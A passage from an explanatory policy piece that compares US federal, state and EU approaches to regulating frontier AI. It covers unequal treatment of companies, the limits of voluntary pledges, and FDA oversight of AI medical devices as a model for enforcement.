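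Governments can also treat companies unequally. The Commerce Department singled out Anthropic in June without a published standard, and American companies may face different rules in each state. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a frontier safety bill had passed in Illinois by the time Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, which would have restricted state laws for three years. A national law with public criteria would treat companies more equally than federal action without a published standard or rules that vary by state.

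Laws also allow governments to punish companies, while breaking a voluntary pledge risks only embarrassment. Neither the EU nor California has publicly reported a fine under the new testing laws, so there is little evidence so far of punishment in practice. The prospect of legal duties may still have influenced companies, since several published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached.

Sanctions work best when a regulator can judge what it regulates. Rost rates the US regime for medical devices "strong" on accountability, partly because the FDA reviews evidence before a device is sold and can withdraw its authorisation. By early 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Most were narrow systems that its reviewers can assess, and none used generative AI. A regulator with the same powers over frontier models could enforce a cyber test sooner than a test for loss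 of control, because nobody has a settled method for testing loss of control.
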